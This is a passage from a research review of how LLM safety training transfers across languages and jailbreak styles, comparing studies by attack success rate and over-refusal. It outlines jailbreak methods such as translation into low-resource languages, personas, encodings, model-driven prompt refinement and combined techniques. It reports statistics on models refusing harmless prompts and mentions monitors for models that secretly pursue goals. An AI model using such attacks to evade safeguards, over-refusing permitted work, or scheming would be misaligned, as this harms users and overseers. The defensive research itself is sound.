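| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |

Olmo had no failures on the 200 English prompts, so an English-only test would have missed its failures in other languages. Chance is unlikely to explain the low English rate, because a model with a true rate above about 1.5% would rarely have no failures on 200 prompts. Llama shows the opposite pattern and fails most often in English. The translated prompts also contain new harmful terms, which may explain part of the difference between languages for either model.

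On a second set of 500 requests, Gemma also did worse after translation (3.2% against 0.8%), while Llama again did slightly better. Qwen3.5-27B stayed near zero but refused 17% of the harmless prompts in that set. The true over-refusal rates may be lower, because expert speakers of the languages agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels they checked.

Safety training also leaves gaps within a language. Neuwinger and colleagues filled some blanks in their prompt templates with local groups, institutions and events. When the rest of the wording stayed the same, these prompts succeeded about as often as those with generic terms, but the two kinds shared fewer than half of their successful requests. A developer who only translates English safety data would miss some of these failures.

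### Safety training in four languages, tested in ten

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained models on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. They tested the models in those four languages and six others using MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in each language. For ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they used safe responses written by GPT-4o.

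They compared this with their own method, multilingual self-distillation (MSD), which needs no written responses. MSD uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives a harmful request in the target language, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English. The student receives only the request in the target language. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, word by word, while the teacher stays frozen.

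The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent. The MSD results are for the version in which the student writes the training responses.

| Language | In training data | Qwen-3-8B, before | SFT | MSD | Llama-3-8B, before | SFT | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 13.7 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | Yes | 6.3 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 10.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Arabic | Yes | 12.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 11.4 | 11.1 | 1.3 |
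| Bengali | Yes | 22.2 | 8.9 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Italian | No | 14.0 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 22.5 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Vietnamese | No | 10.5 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 13.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Korean | No | 13.3 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 17.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Thai | No | 9.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 10.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Javanese | No | 19.7 | 35.9 | 16.8 | 39.4 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| Swahili | No | 94.9 | 96.2 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 50.8 | 4.1 |

SFT on Qwen-3-8B lowered the average ASR from 13.7% to 4.9% in the four training languages, and from 11.8% to 4.8% in Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai, which were not in the training data. Refusals therefore transferred well to languages that Qwen handles competently, but they did not transfer to Swahili, and in Javanese the ASR nearly doubled.

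The rise in Javanese may not be a general effect. On a second set of 500 harmful prompts, the ASR in Javanese fell slightly after the same training, from 18.0% to 16.6%. For Llama, whether a language was in the training data was also a poor predictor of how much SFT helped. SFT barely changed the ASR in Arabic, a training language, but cut it from 39.4% to 6.3% in Javanese.

SFT also cut Llama's average score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.2% to 17.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model had probably stopped answering many questions in a usable form, so some of its apparent safety may reflect a general failure to respond properly. MSD left the score unchanged at 48.2%.

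The teacher is a more direct test of mismatched generalisation because it has the same parameters as the untrained model. Adding the English version and the instruction cut average ASR over the ten languages from 21.7% to 5.7% on Qwen-3-8B, and from 21.2% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. Both models could therefore refuse many requests they had been answering. However, Qin and colleagues wrote the instruction to bring out safe reasoning, so the English text may not account for the whole effect.

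### Harmful answers or incoherent ones?

Qin and colleagues count an answer as a successful attack if it is unsafe or invalid, and invalid answers include text that is ungrammatical or irrelevant to the question. Qwen-3-8B's 95% attack success rate (ASR) in Swahili therefore does not measure how often it gave harmful help. After MSD, the Swahili ASR of 67.6% consisted of 61.0% invalid answers and only 6.7% unsafe ones.

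This breakdown covers the models trained with MSD, so it does not show how many of the original model's answers were harmful. One example from the original model suggests that it was sometimes incoherent too. Qwen misread a question about sexual exploitation as one about money for a wedding, then repeated a meaningless phrase. Qin and colleagues classify this as unsafe reasoning, but it looks more like a failure to understand Swahili.

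Invalid answers are reportedly a problem for the Qwen models in Swahili but negligible for other models and languages. If so, Llama's original Swahili ASR of 69.5% is much better evidence of a safety gap than Qwen's higher figure.

Results from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason. Qin and colleagues report a Swahili ASR of 99% for the older Qwen-2.5-7B on MultiJail. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 56% for the same model and benchmark, though its figures for the other languages are only a few points lower than Qin and colleagues'. Both cite the same earlier judging procedure. The Swahili gap may come from how each team generated the answers or how it counted incoherent ones.

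### How models represent harmful requests in African languages

A model's internal activations can show whether it treats a request in another language as it treats a harmful one in English. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examined this in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activations for safe English prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a direction, $r_{\text{en}}$. The same subtraction in another language gives $r_\ell$. The share of the English signal that survives is

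$$\frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%.$$

A value of 100% means harmful prompts in the other language move the activations as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. Zero means they don't move the activations along it, and a negative value means they move them the opposite way. The table shows the results for literal translations at the models' sixteenth layer.

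| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%. The exception is Llama in Swahili, and native speakers also found that Llama refused relatively well in that language. Rewriting the prompts to fit local culture changed the values by only a few points.

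Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models understand many of these requests but do not connect them to refusal. In one case that fits this explanation well, Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent Swahili. But the models also often repeated the prompt, switched languages or produced corrupted Amharic script, which the explanation accounts for less well. Models also tend to split Amharic words into many small pieces, which could distort the activations before any judgement about harm. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call their evidence correlational.

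They also tested behaviour by calculating the probability that a model would begin with a standard refusal phrase, which averaged about 1%. If the English signal drove refusals, languages that kept more of it should have had higher probabilities. But Hausa, which kept almost none of the signal, had the highest probability, 3.6%, while Swahili had 0.2%. The comparison is rough because these are averages over several models and a refusal in unusual words would not count. Still, it is another reason to doubt that the surviving signal reliably measures safety.

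### Ability comes before vulnerability

An attacker cannot get useful harmful instructions through a language the model cannot read or write. Encodings test this better than languages in some ways, because decoding recovers the original request exactly, whereas translation may change its meaning or tone. Wei and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 fits this claim, since only GPT-4 could read the encoded requests well enough to be attacked through them.

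A simple calculation shows how risk could depend on ability. Let $a$ be the probability that a model understands a request in some form well enough to answer it, and let $r$ be the probability that it refuses a harmful request it has understood. The probability of a useful harmful answer is then

$$a(1-r).$$

If $r$ stays at 0.2, the risk grows with ability, up to 0.8. If refusal instead improves as fast as understanding, so that $r = a$, the risk is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.09 when $a$ is 0.1, 0.25 when $a$ is 0.5, and about 0.05 when $a$ is 0.95. The risk rises and then falls even though refusal never lags behind understanding. If refusal lags, the peak is higher and occurs at a higher $a$.

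This curve is a hypothesis, and the evidence covers only parts of it. After MSD, Qwen-3-8B's Swahili answers were mostly incoherent and rarely harmful, which looks like the low-ability end. Qwen3.5-27B could be at the other end, since almost no attacks on it succeeded in 60 languages. But the two models differ in size and training, and the studies used different prompts and judges. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which prompts that mixed several languages got past GPT-3.5's safeguards up to 67% of the time and GPT-4's up to 40%. The lower figure for GPT-4 is consistent with risk falling as ability increases, but OpenAI may also have changed the safety training.

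Yang and colleagues provide evidence that a model's recognition of harm improves with its ability in a language. They trained a small classifier on English, Chinese and Korean to identify harmful requests from a model's activations, then tested it on Swahili. Across the Qwen-2.5 models, the classifier's accuracy rose with the model's score on a general knowledge test in Swahili and then levelled off. However, Qwen-2.5-7B had an ASR of 56% in Swahili, so its refusals may not have depended on the information that the classifier found.

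### Safety data in more languages

The most direct remedy is to add the missing languages to the safety data. Neuwinger and colleagues used their method of blanks to expand 2,000 English requests into a training set of harmful prompts and harmless counterparts in 44 languages. They applied SFT to several models, then trained them further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using responses from each fine-tuned model.

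On Llama-3.1-8B, the two steps together cut the attack success rate on the multilingual HarmBench prompts from 15.9% to 2.0%. Languages outside the training set improved about as much as those in it. These figures do not separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more safety examples, but the transfer shows that a developer may not need data in every language.

SFT alone raised Llama's over-refusal on the matching harmless prompts from 4.5% to 14.1%, and DPO brought it back down to 5.3%. But Olmo-3-7B's over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 28.4% after SFT and fell only to 19.8% after DPO, while its ASR fell from 21.5% to 2.9%. Llama also lost some general ability, with its score on school maths problems falling from 84.0% to 68.5%.

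On OR-Bench, a separate test of over-refusal, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8% after both steps. Part of this rise may be appropriate, because the judge model classed about 20% of the prompts as harmful. If that estimate is right, a model that refused only the harmful prompts would have a refusal rate of about 20%.

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested how much the choice of training languages matters. They started from Llama 3.1 models whose refusals had been disabled by removing a direction from their activations. They then trained these models with DPO in up to 12 European languages, pairing a refusal with a harmful answer to each harmful prompt. The table gives average ASR for six high-resource languages, including English and German, and six lower-resource ones, including Polish and Latvian.

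| Training languages | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

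After English-only training, the 70B model had an attack success rate of 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training on all twelve languages brought both below 2%, but the twelve-language set also had twelve times as many pairs, so the improvement may come from the number of examples rather than the diversity of languages. The 8B model did worse in the lower-resource languages when trained on all twelve languages than when trained on English alone.

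Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is insufficient. That is a fair reading of the 70B results, but much of the training's effect did transfer to other languages. With fewer than 3,000 English pairs, ASR in the lower-resource languages fell from 68.7% to 9.1% on the larger model and from 59.0% to 3.3% on the smaller one. Some of this transfer may come from Meta's original safety training, since disabling a model's refusals may not erase everything it learned about refusing.

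Training on more languages did not reduce general knowledge scores. Over-refusal is a greater concern, because every training pair had a harmful prompt and a refusal as the preferred response. The pairs included no examples of answering a harmless question that sounds dangerous.

### Aligning by meaning at a middle layer

LASA (language-agnostic semantic alignment) tries to make safety training depend less on the language of a request. Yang and colleagues first look for the layer where a model's activations depend most on meaning and least on language. For each layer, they measure how tightly the activations cluster when grouped by request and when grouped by language, using a standard measure of clustering called the silhouette score, $S$. They choose the layer $l$ with the largest value of

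$$S_l(\text{request}) - S_l(\text{language}).$$

In the seven models they examined, this layer was between 44% and 68% of the way through the network. Earlier layers and later ones, where the model prepares its reply, grouped prompts mainly by language. Next, they train the small classifier on activations from the chosen layer to estimate whether a request is harmful. Finally, they train the model to use the classifier's score when it writes a response.

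With safety data in only English, Chinese and Korean, LASA cut the attack success rate for Swahili prompts on MultiJail from 56% to 13% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Six ordinary training methods using the same three languages left the rate between 44% and 57%. For Llama-3.1-8B, LASA cut the Swahili rate from 46% to 8%, compared with 19% for the best ordinary methods. It also cut Llama's average attack success rate across ten languages and two benchmarks from 24.7% to 2.8%.

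LASA's advantage did not hold in Bengali. On translated HarmBench prompts, its attack success rate (ASR) was 17% on Llama and 16% on Qwen, compared with 15% and 14% for the best ordinary methods. The choice of layer mattered. When the classifier used the final layer, average ASR on Llama rose to 8.0%, worse than the best ordinary method's 4.4%.

These results help explain how transfer can succeed despite the low values in Oppong and colleagues' study. They found that Swahili requests kept none of the English signal on Qwen 2.5, yet LASA's classifier could detect harm in Swahili on the same family of models. Oppong and colleagues measured a single direction derived from English at layer 16, whereas the classifier was trained on three languages and used layer 19 on Qwen-2.5-7B. A model can therefore carry information about harm that the English direction does not capture.

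LASA left scores on general tests of knowledge and maths roughly unchanged or slightly better, but these tests do not measure over-refusal. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless request, it could push the model towards refusing, and this might happen more often in languages the model understands poorly.

Emoji prompts test whether LASA also works across formats. When the emoji closely matched the meaning of the written request, ASR was 29% for the original model, 3% with LASA and 4% with SFT. When the model had to work out the meaning in several steps, the figures were 33%, 11% and 10%. Ordinary safety training on text (SFT) thus transferred to emoji about as well as LASA did, even though it had largely failed to transfer to Swahili.

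## Does safety training on more kinds of attack protect against unseen ones?

Refusals that a model learns in a few languages often carry over to others, and the same could happen with attack styles. That would help developers, who can only train on attacks they know about, while attackers keep inventing new ones. Three groups of researchers have compared models trained on fewer and more kinds of attack, and they disagree about how much the variety helps. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how closely their test attacks resembled the training attacks.

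### One attack method or six

In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured three kinds of diversity in safety data: wording, malicious intent (the kind of harm a request aims at) and jailbreak tactic, which corresponds to attack style. They then varied each in turn.

An automated pipeline produced TRIDENT-Core, a dataset of 26,311 examples. It starts from 14 categories of harm used by Llama Guard, such as violent crime and defamation. An uncensored language model writes scenarios for each category and creates characters who might appear in them, with occupations, personalities and life histories. It then creates acquaintances of those characters, which extends the data to kinds of harm outside the original categories. Finally, the model writes harmful requests in each character's voice, so a politician's requests are worded differently from a criminal's. Filters drop any request that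 Llama Guard classifies as safe or that closely repeats the wording of an earlier one. GPT-4o-mini writes a safe response to each remaining request.

A second dataset, TRIDENT-Edge, adds attack styles and has 18,773 examples. Wu and colleagues rewrote each request with six attack methods, including encodings, less common languages and personas. They then picked one of the six versions at random and replaced the original with it if it got past Llama-3.1-8B.

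TRIDENT-Core is unusually varied by its paper's measures. When GPT-4o-mini sorted the dataset's requests into 100 kinds of malicious intent, the distribution had an entropy of 6.21, compared with 5.08 to 5.56 for six earlier datasets. These figures must use base-2 logarithms, since the entropy of 100 categories is at most 4.6 with natural logarithms. TRIDENT-Core is therefore as diverse as a dataset spread evenly over $2^{6.21} \approx 74$ categories, compared with about 47 for the most diverse earlier dataset.

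To test the effect of attack styles, Wu and colleagues made three training sets from the same requests. One disguised every request with a single grammatical change. Another used a method that mixes several kinds of rewriting. The third was the part of TRIDENT-Edge that covers the same requests, with all six methods. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each set. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on seven sets of test prompts. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o-mini rated the response 5 out of 5 for harm.

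| Test prompts | Before training | Grammatical change only | Mixed rewriting only | Six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| XSTest, with the grammatical change | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| AdvBench, with personas | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| SC-Safety (in Chinese) | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% |
| StrongREJECT | 25% | 17% | 18% | 9% |
| DAN | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |

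The model trained on six methods did best or tied for best on every test. Personas were the clearest example of a gap left by narrow training. Training on the grammatical change cut ASR from 41% to 12% on tests that used the same change, but gave no protection against personas.

However, both the grammatical change and personas are among the six methods in TRIDENT-Edge, so the six-method model had already trained on the kinds of attack used in those two tests. Over all seven tests, its average ASR was 10.0%, compared with 19.9% for the model trained on mixed rewriting, a difference of 9.9 percentage points. Without those two tests, the difference falls to 5.0 points (11.6% against 16.6%).

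With only one model trained on each dataset, a difference of 5 points is not much larger than the expected noise. In the DataDecide models, Chang and colleagues found that reordering the later training examples changed ASR by about 2 points, which gives a standard error of about 3 points for the difference between two models. Those models were smaller and the test prompts were different, so this is only a rough guide.

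The six-method set may also have been harder. Its rewritten prompts had all got past Llama-3.1-8B, while Wu and colleagues describe no such filter for the other two sets. A model may learn more from prompts it currently fails on than from prompts it already refuses. Wu and colleagues also used their data to attack Llama-3-8B, and TRIDENT-Edge succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 27% to 42% for any single method. They credit the mixture of tactics, but the filter would raise the success rate even without a mixture, because it selected prompts that had already worked on a closely related model.

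Varied wording helped too. With 3,000 examples in each training set, ASR averaged 12% over seven tests for TRIDENT-Core and 19% for two less varied versions, one with simpler vocabulary and one made up of the examples that were most alike. Selecting similar examples probably also narrows their topics, so this experiment does not completely isolate wording. Wu and colleagues also tested variety in malicious intent by comparing training on two categories of harm with training on all 14. Training on two worked slightly better in those categories and worse in the other 12.

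### Preference training with up to twelve styles

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025). They collected 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets, labelled them with 27 topics, and disguised them in 20 attack styles. The full dataset, Egida, has 61,830 prompts. They reserved nine of the attack styles and three broad groups of topics for testing, so no model trained on them.

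They started from four chat models that had already had safety training: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Each model answered the training prompts, and they paired each unsafe answer with a safe response from another model. They used these pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the safe response as the better one. This produced between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model.

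Training on these pairs lowered ASR by 10% to 30%, apparently in percentage points, on attack styles and topics absent from the training data. Most of the improvement came within the first 2,000 examples, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving steadily as the data grew. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs would cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

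Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then trained models on subsets with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 attack styles, and others with 1, 2, 4 or 6 topics. (The training data has 11 attack styles, so the twelfth is presumably the undisguised requests.) More variety lowered the attack success rate in some cases, but not significantly overall, and the number of examples had a stronger effect. They conclude that keeping a variety of styles and topics helps but is not essential.

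The starting model also mattered. After training on 1,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both families had pretraining corpora of more than 15 trillion tokens and had already been through DPO, and the researchers found nothing in the published reports to explain the difference. The most effective attack style also varied from model to model, even within a family, so a developer can't choose which styles to train on by looking up which ones worked on another model. Chang and colleagues found similar variation in the DataDecide models.

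### More refusals, more over-refusal

Every preferred response in Egida is a safe reply to a harmful request, so a model trained on it could learn to refuse harmless requests too. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues checked for this with harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Refusal rates stayed fairly stable for three of the four models, but for Llama-3.1-70B they rose sharply after about 2,000 training examples and passed 20% at close to 4,000. That model was also the safest of the four against attacks, so some of its safety may come from a general tendency to refuse.

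Even a small model could over-refuse when trained on much larger datasets. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues added data from three other sources to make sets of 10,000 to 100,000 examples. At 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the prompts in the main OR-Bench set and 70% in its harder subset. Qwen-2.5-72B remained stable even with the largest dataset. Models differ greatly in how many refusals they can train on before they over-refuse.

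The exact refusal rates are uncertain because they come from keyword matching, which would count a reply as a refusal if it began with an apology and then answered properly. However, Llama-3.1-70B's style of answering had clearly changed, because it also did much worse on a test that compared its written answers with reference answers, while its scores on multiple-choice questions barely changed.

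Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also tried replacing part of the safety data with ordinary preference data on harmless topics. ASR was higher with every mixture they tested, and they advise against mixing in harmless data. However, they didn't measure whether mixing reduced over-refusal, which also matters in deciding whether to use it. The harmless data was also general-purpose, and harmless requests that resemble attacks might have worked differently.

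### Drafting an answer before checking it

A jailbreak prompt can disguise the purpose of a harmful request, but the answer often makes that purpose obvious. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called Answer-Then-Check. The model first writes a short summary of the answer it would give, then compares the summary with a list of safety policies and either answers or declines. The user sees only the final response.

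If the method works as intended, training needs to cover fewer attack styles. A summary of the harmful answer would look much the same whether the request was written as role-play or as code, so the model could apply one learned judgement to many kinds of input.

The training set, ReSA, has 80,426 examples. More than half are harmless requests, many of which imitate the form of a jailbreak. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on ReSA, Llama-3.1-8B's ASR fell from 50% to 10%, averaged over plain requests and seven kinds of attack. The model also refused fewer harmless requests on XSTest, down from 6.4% to 2.8%. The check still failed in 8% of cases when another model had refined the prompts through repeated attempts. In those cases, Llama wrote a harmful summary and then judged it safe.

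To test how much the attack types in the training data mattered, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on two versions of ReSA. One contained about 63,000 examples derived from WildJailbreak, which already covers many attack styles. The full version added examples made with three more attack methods: refinement by another model, persuasion, and automatic variation of templates. The table gives ASR on StrongREJECT requests, as scored by two automated judges.

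| Attack | Among the added methods? | Llama Guard: 63,000 | Llama Guard: 80,000 | HarmBench judge: 63,000 | HarmBench judge: 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement by another model | Yes | 30.7% | 15.7% | 13.4% | 6.1% |
| Persuasion | Yes | 25.2% | 5.1% | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| Refinement with a branching search | No | 25.6% | 14.4% | 21.1% | 9.9% |
| Mixed rewriting | No | 26.2% | 15.3% | 7.4% | 3.2% |
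| Nested fiction | No | 2.2% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Adding the three methods helped against two of the three other attacks, and there was almost no room for improvement against the third. Cao and colleagues conclude that exposure to more varied attacks makes safety training more robust.

But the full version also had about 17,000 more examples. The increase was especially large for disguised harmful requests, which rose by about half, from 15,050 to 22,763. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of new attack types from the effect of more examples.

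The unseen attack that uses refinement with a branching search also closely resembles ordinary refinement by another model, which was in the new data. In both, one language model repeatedly revises prompts for another. The improvement against mixed rewriting is better evidence that the training transfers to a different kind of attack, although WildJailbreak may contain similar prompts.

Cao and colleagues also report that 500 examples gave results comparable to the full dataset of 80,426. They drew the 500 at random, so the smaller set kept roughly the same mix of attack types. About 48 would have been harmful requests disguised with one of the three added methods. The result suggests that a developer can use far fewer examples while keeping their variety.

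The comparison with small training sets provides less evidence about unseen attacks. Cao and colleagues tested the models trained on small sets only on plain requests and three attacks. Two of the attacks used methods in the training data, and the third, nested fiction, rarely worked on any of the ReSA models. The models trained on small sets also made 15 passes through their data instead of two, with smaller batches. Even so, the model trained on 500 examples processed 7,500 examples, counting repeats, compared with about 161,000 for the full set.

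### Why do the studies disagree?

The three experiments differ in almost every part of their design, as the table shows.

| | TRIDENT | Egida | ReSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B, described as unaligned | Four chat models with safety training | Qwen-2.5-7B chat model |
| Training method | SFT | DPO | SFT with a draft and a check |
| Attack variety | One method or six | 1 to 12 styles | WildJailbreak, with or without three more methods |
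| Number of examples | Fixed | Also varied | 63,000 or 80,000 |
| Test attacks | Some used in training | None used in training | Some used in training |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini, highest rating only | Llama Guard | Llama Guard and two others |
| Effect of more variety | Average ASR of 10%, against 20% and 24% | No significant overall effect | Average ASR of 10%, against 25% |

The similarity between training and test attacks explains more of the pattern than any other difference. Nearly two thirds of TRIDENT's advantage over its stronger single method came from two tests that used methods from the six-method training set. In ReSA, the added data included persuasion, and the ASR for persuasion fell by 20 points as measured by Llama Guard, while the ASR for the two unseen attacks with room for improvement fell by about 11. Egida excluded the test styles from training, and the effect of variety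 largely disappeared. Chang and colleagues' experiment also fits this pattern, since replacing the safety data mainly changed the success of prompts resembling the WildJailbreak examples they had removed.

Egida's test may have been too narrow to detect a general benefit, however. Seven of its nine test styles are variants of a single attack. Suppose that attacks fall into ten equally common families, and that training on any member of a family protects against the rest of it. One randomly chosen training style would protect against 10% of new attacks on average, and twelve would protect against

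$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 72\%.$$

A test set with many families would show this improvement clearly. If nearly all the test attacks came from one family, the measured benefit would depend on whether any training style belonged to it. Adding styles from other families would barely change the test result, even though they protected against other attacks. The families in this example are invented, but the same problem affects any test that counts variants of one attack as separate styles.

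The starting model could also matter. Wu and colleagues' model gave extremely harmful answers to 85% of prompts from TRIDENT-Edge, while Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B did so for only 31%. A model that rarely refuses harmful requests has a lot to learn from each new attack style. The models in the Egida study had already been through extensive safety training, so another ten styles may have added little. But Cao and colleagues also started from a chat model and found a clear improvement, so variety can still help after earlier safety training.

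The difference in training method is another possible explanation. Egida's DPO pairs trained each model to avoid its own harmful answers. Those answers may look similar however the request was disguised, in which case a model would learn nearly as much from one attack style as from twelve. SFT only shows the model safe responses to particular prompts, so it may depend more on which prompts are included. None of these studies tested this explanation by comparing the two methods on the same sets of attacks.

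Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that the number of examples matters most, but two of Cao and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't explain the improvement in ReSA. Cao's model trained on 500 examples did about as well as the one trained on 80,426. And when Qwen was trained on all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples with ordinary responses, its average ASR was 35%, compared with 25% for the 63,000 examples in the Answer-Then-Check format. The way the model learned to respond mattered more here than a fourfold difference in data. But the smaller Answer-Then-Check set did worse against automatically varied templates. Its ASR was 25%, compared with under 1% after ordinary training, according to the HarmBench judge.

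The effect sizes are hard to compare because they depend on how responses were judged. With mixed rewriting, the fuller ReSA set brought an improvement of 10.9 points under Llama Guard but 4.2 under the HarmBench judge. Wu and colleagues counted only the most harmful responses, so a model could lower its ASR by giving milder harmful answers without refusing more often. In the Egida study, Llama Guard's labels matched human labels 78% of the time, after excluding cases that people marked as uncertain. Errors of that size could hide a small benefit from variety. Still, the fuller ReSA set did better on average under every judge used in that study, so the choice of judge alone is unlikely to explain why one study found a benefit and another did not.

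### Defences that barely need variety

A model may not need many training attacks if it already recognises harmful requests and only has to learn to act on that recognition. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) trains a model to resist jailbreaks by adjusting the strength of a few selected attention heads. One experiment varied the harmful examples while keeping the training settings the same.

| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Over-refusal |
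|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 96.44% | 10.32% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.32% | 11.12% |
| Computer-optimised strings | 97.18% | 11.44% |
| All three | 96.58% | 10.08% |

Training only on plain requests, without jailbreaks, worked as well as training on all three types. The model trained only on human-written jailbreaks rejected slightly more attacks than the one trained on all three. If the combined set pooled the other three, it had more examples as well as more variety, and neither improved the results.

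The differences are small, and there was little room for improvement because about 97% of attacks were already rejected. The results also come from a method that adjusts existing components of the model. They may not apply to SFT, which changes the model more broadly and could tie refusals more closely to the wording of the training prompts.

The evidence on guard models, separate classifiers that watch for bad behaviour, is also mixed. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compared guards trained on one extra dataset with guards trained on several. It tested every guard on a kind of failure missing from its extra data. Broader training reliably caught more cases of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own, but on other kinds of failure it made little difference or caught fewer cases. These results held across model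 families and sizes, so adding varied data is not a dependable way to prepare a guard for new problems.

### Ordinary rephrasings

An attacker may not need a new style at all. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, tested whether models that refuse a harmful request also refuse naturally worded questions close to it in meaning. They define closeness much as researchers on image classifiers do, but measure it between embeddings. If $e(x)$ is the embedding of the original request $x$, a rephrasing $x'$ has to be natural text that satisfies

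$$1 - \cos\bigl(e(x), e(x')\bigr) < \varepsilon.$$

Other language models wrote the questions without instructions to get past a safeguard. The reported attack success rate was 82% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-3.5. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that safety training relied too much on surface features of a request. Simple paraphrases could also defeat it.

These rates are high partly because the method could generate hundreds of questions for each original request. If one success was enough to count the request as broken, a success rate of about 1% per question could produce figures this high, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' calculation for repeated tries. The study is better evidence that some natural wordings get past safety training than that GPT-4 usually answered rephrased requests. The models are also several generations old.

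Training on many attack styles may not fix a model's weakness to rephrased questions, because these questions contain no recognisable disguise. Training on more varied wordings of plain requests seems a more direct remedy. Wu and colleagues' wording experiment supports this, though it used standard test sets rather than systematic rephrasings of requests the model had refused.

Safety training seems to transfer more easily to new requests than to new attack styles. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, fine-tuned older models on benchmark data and then tested them on a new set of harmful goals, chosen to have little overlap with HarmBench in wording or meaning. The attack success rate fell by 27.9% on HarmBench and by 26.1% on the new goals, so the models had learned more than the particular requests in the benchmark. Because the test used new goals rather than new attack styles,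 it does not show that the models would resist an unfamiliar style.

### Combining attacks that a model resists separately

A model that resists every attack style in its training data may still fail when an attacker combines several. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested this on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*. They report an attack success rate of 14.3% for one technique and 71.4% for a combination of three. They interpret this as mismatched generalisation, in which safety training covers individual techniques but not their combinations.

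The evidence is thin. The study used 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, and the two percentages correspond to success in one category and in five. The difference between them has a p-value of about 0.10 under Fisher's exact test, a standard significance test. Shida and colleagues also tested only one of the three techniques alone, so their figures don't show that the model resisted each one separately. A pair of techniques reached the same 71.4% as all three, which suggests that the choice of pair mattered more than the number of techniques.

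If combinations of attack styles do cause separate failures, a developer cannot collect examples of them all, because twelve styles can form 66 pairs and 4,083 combinations of two or more. Refusals would have to transfer from single styles to combinations, or the model would have to judge something that the disguise does not change, such as the draft answer in Cao and colleagues' method. TRIDENT-Edge applies one method to each request, so it includes few combinations, although some of its methods mix several kinds of rewriting. WildJailbreak combines different tactics within a single prompt.

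## How can safety training cover more without refusing harmless requests?

Training on more attacks can make a model refuse harmless requests, as it did for some of Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' models. Developers can counter this by adding harmless prompts that look like attacks to the training data. They can also use methods that depend less on a long list of attacks, such as teaching a model to reason about safety or using separate classifiers to screen its inputs and outputs.

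### Why harmful examples alone teach the wrong rule

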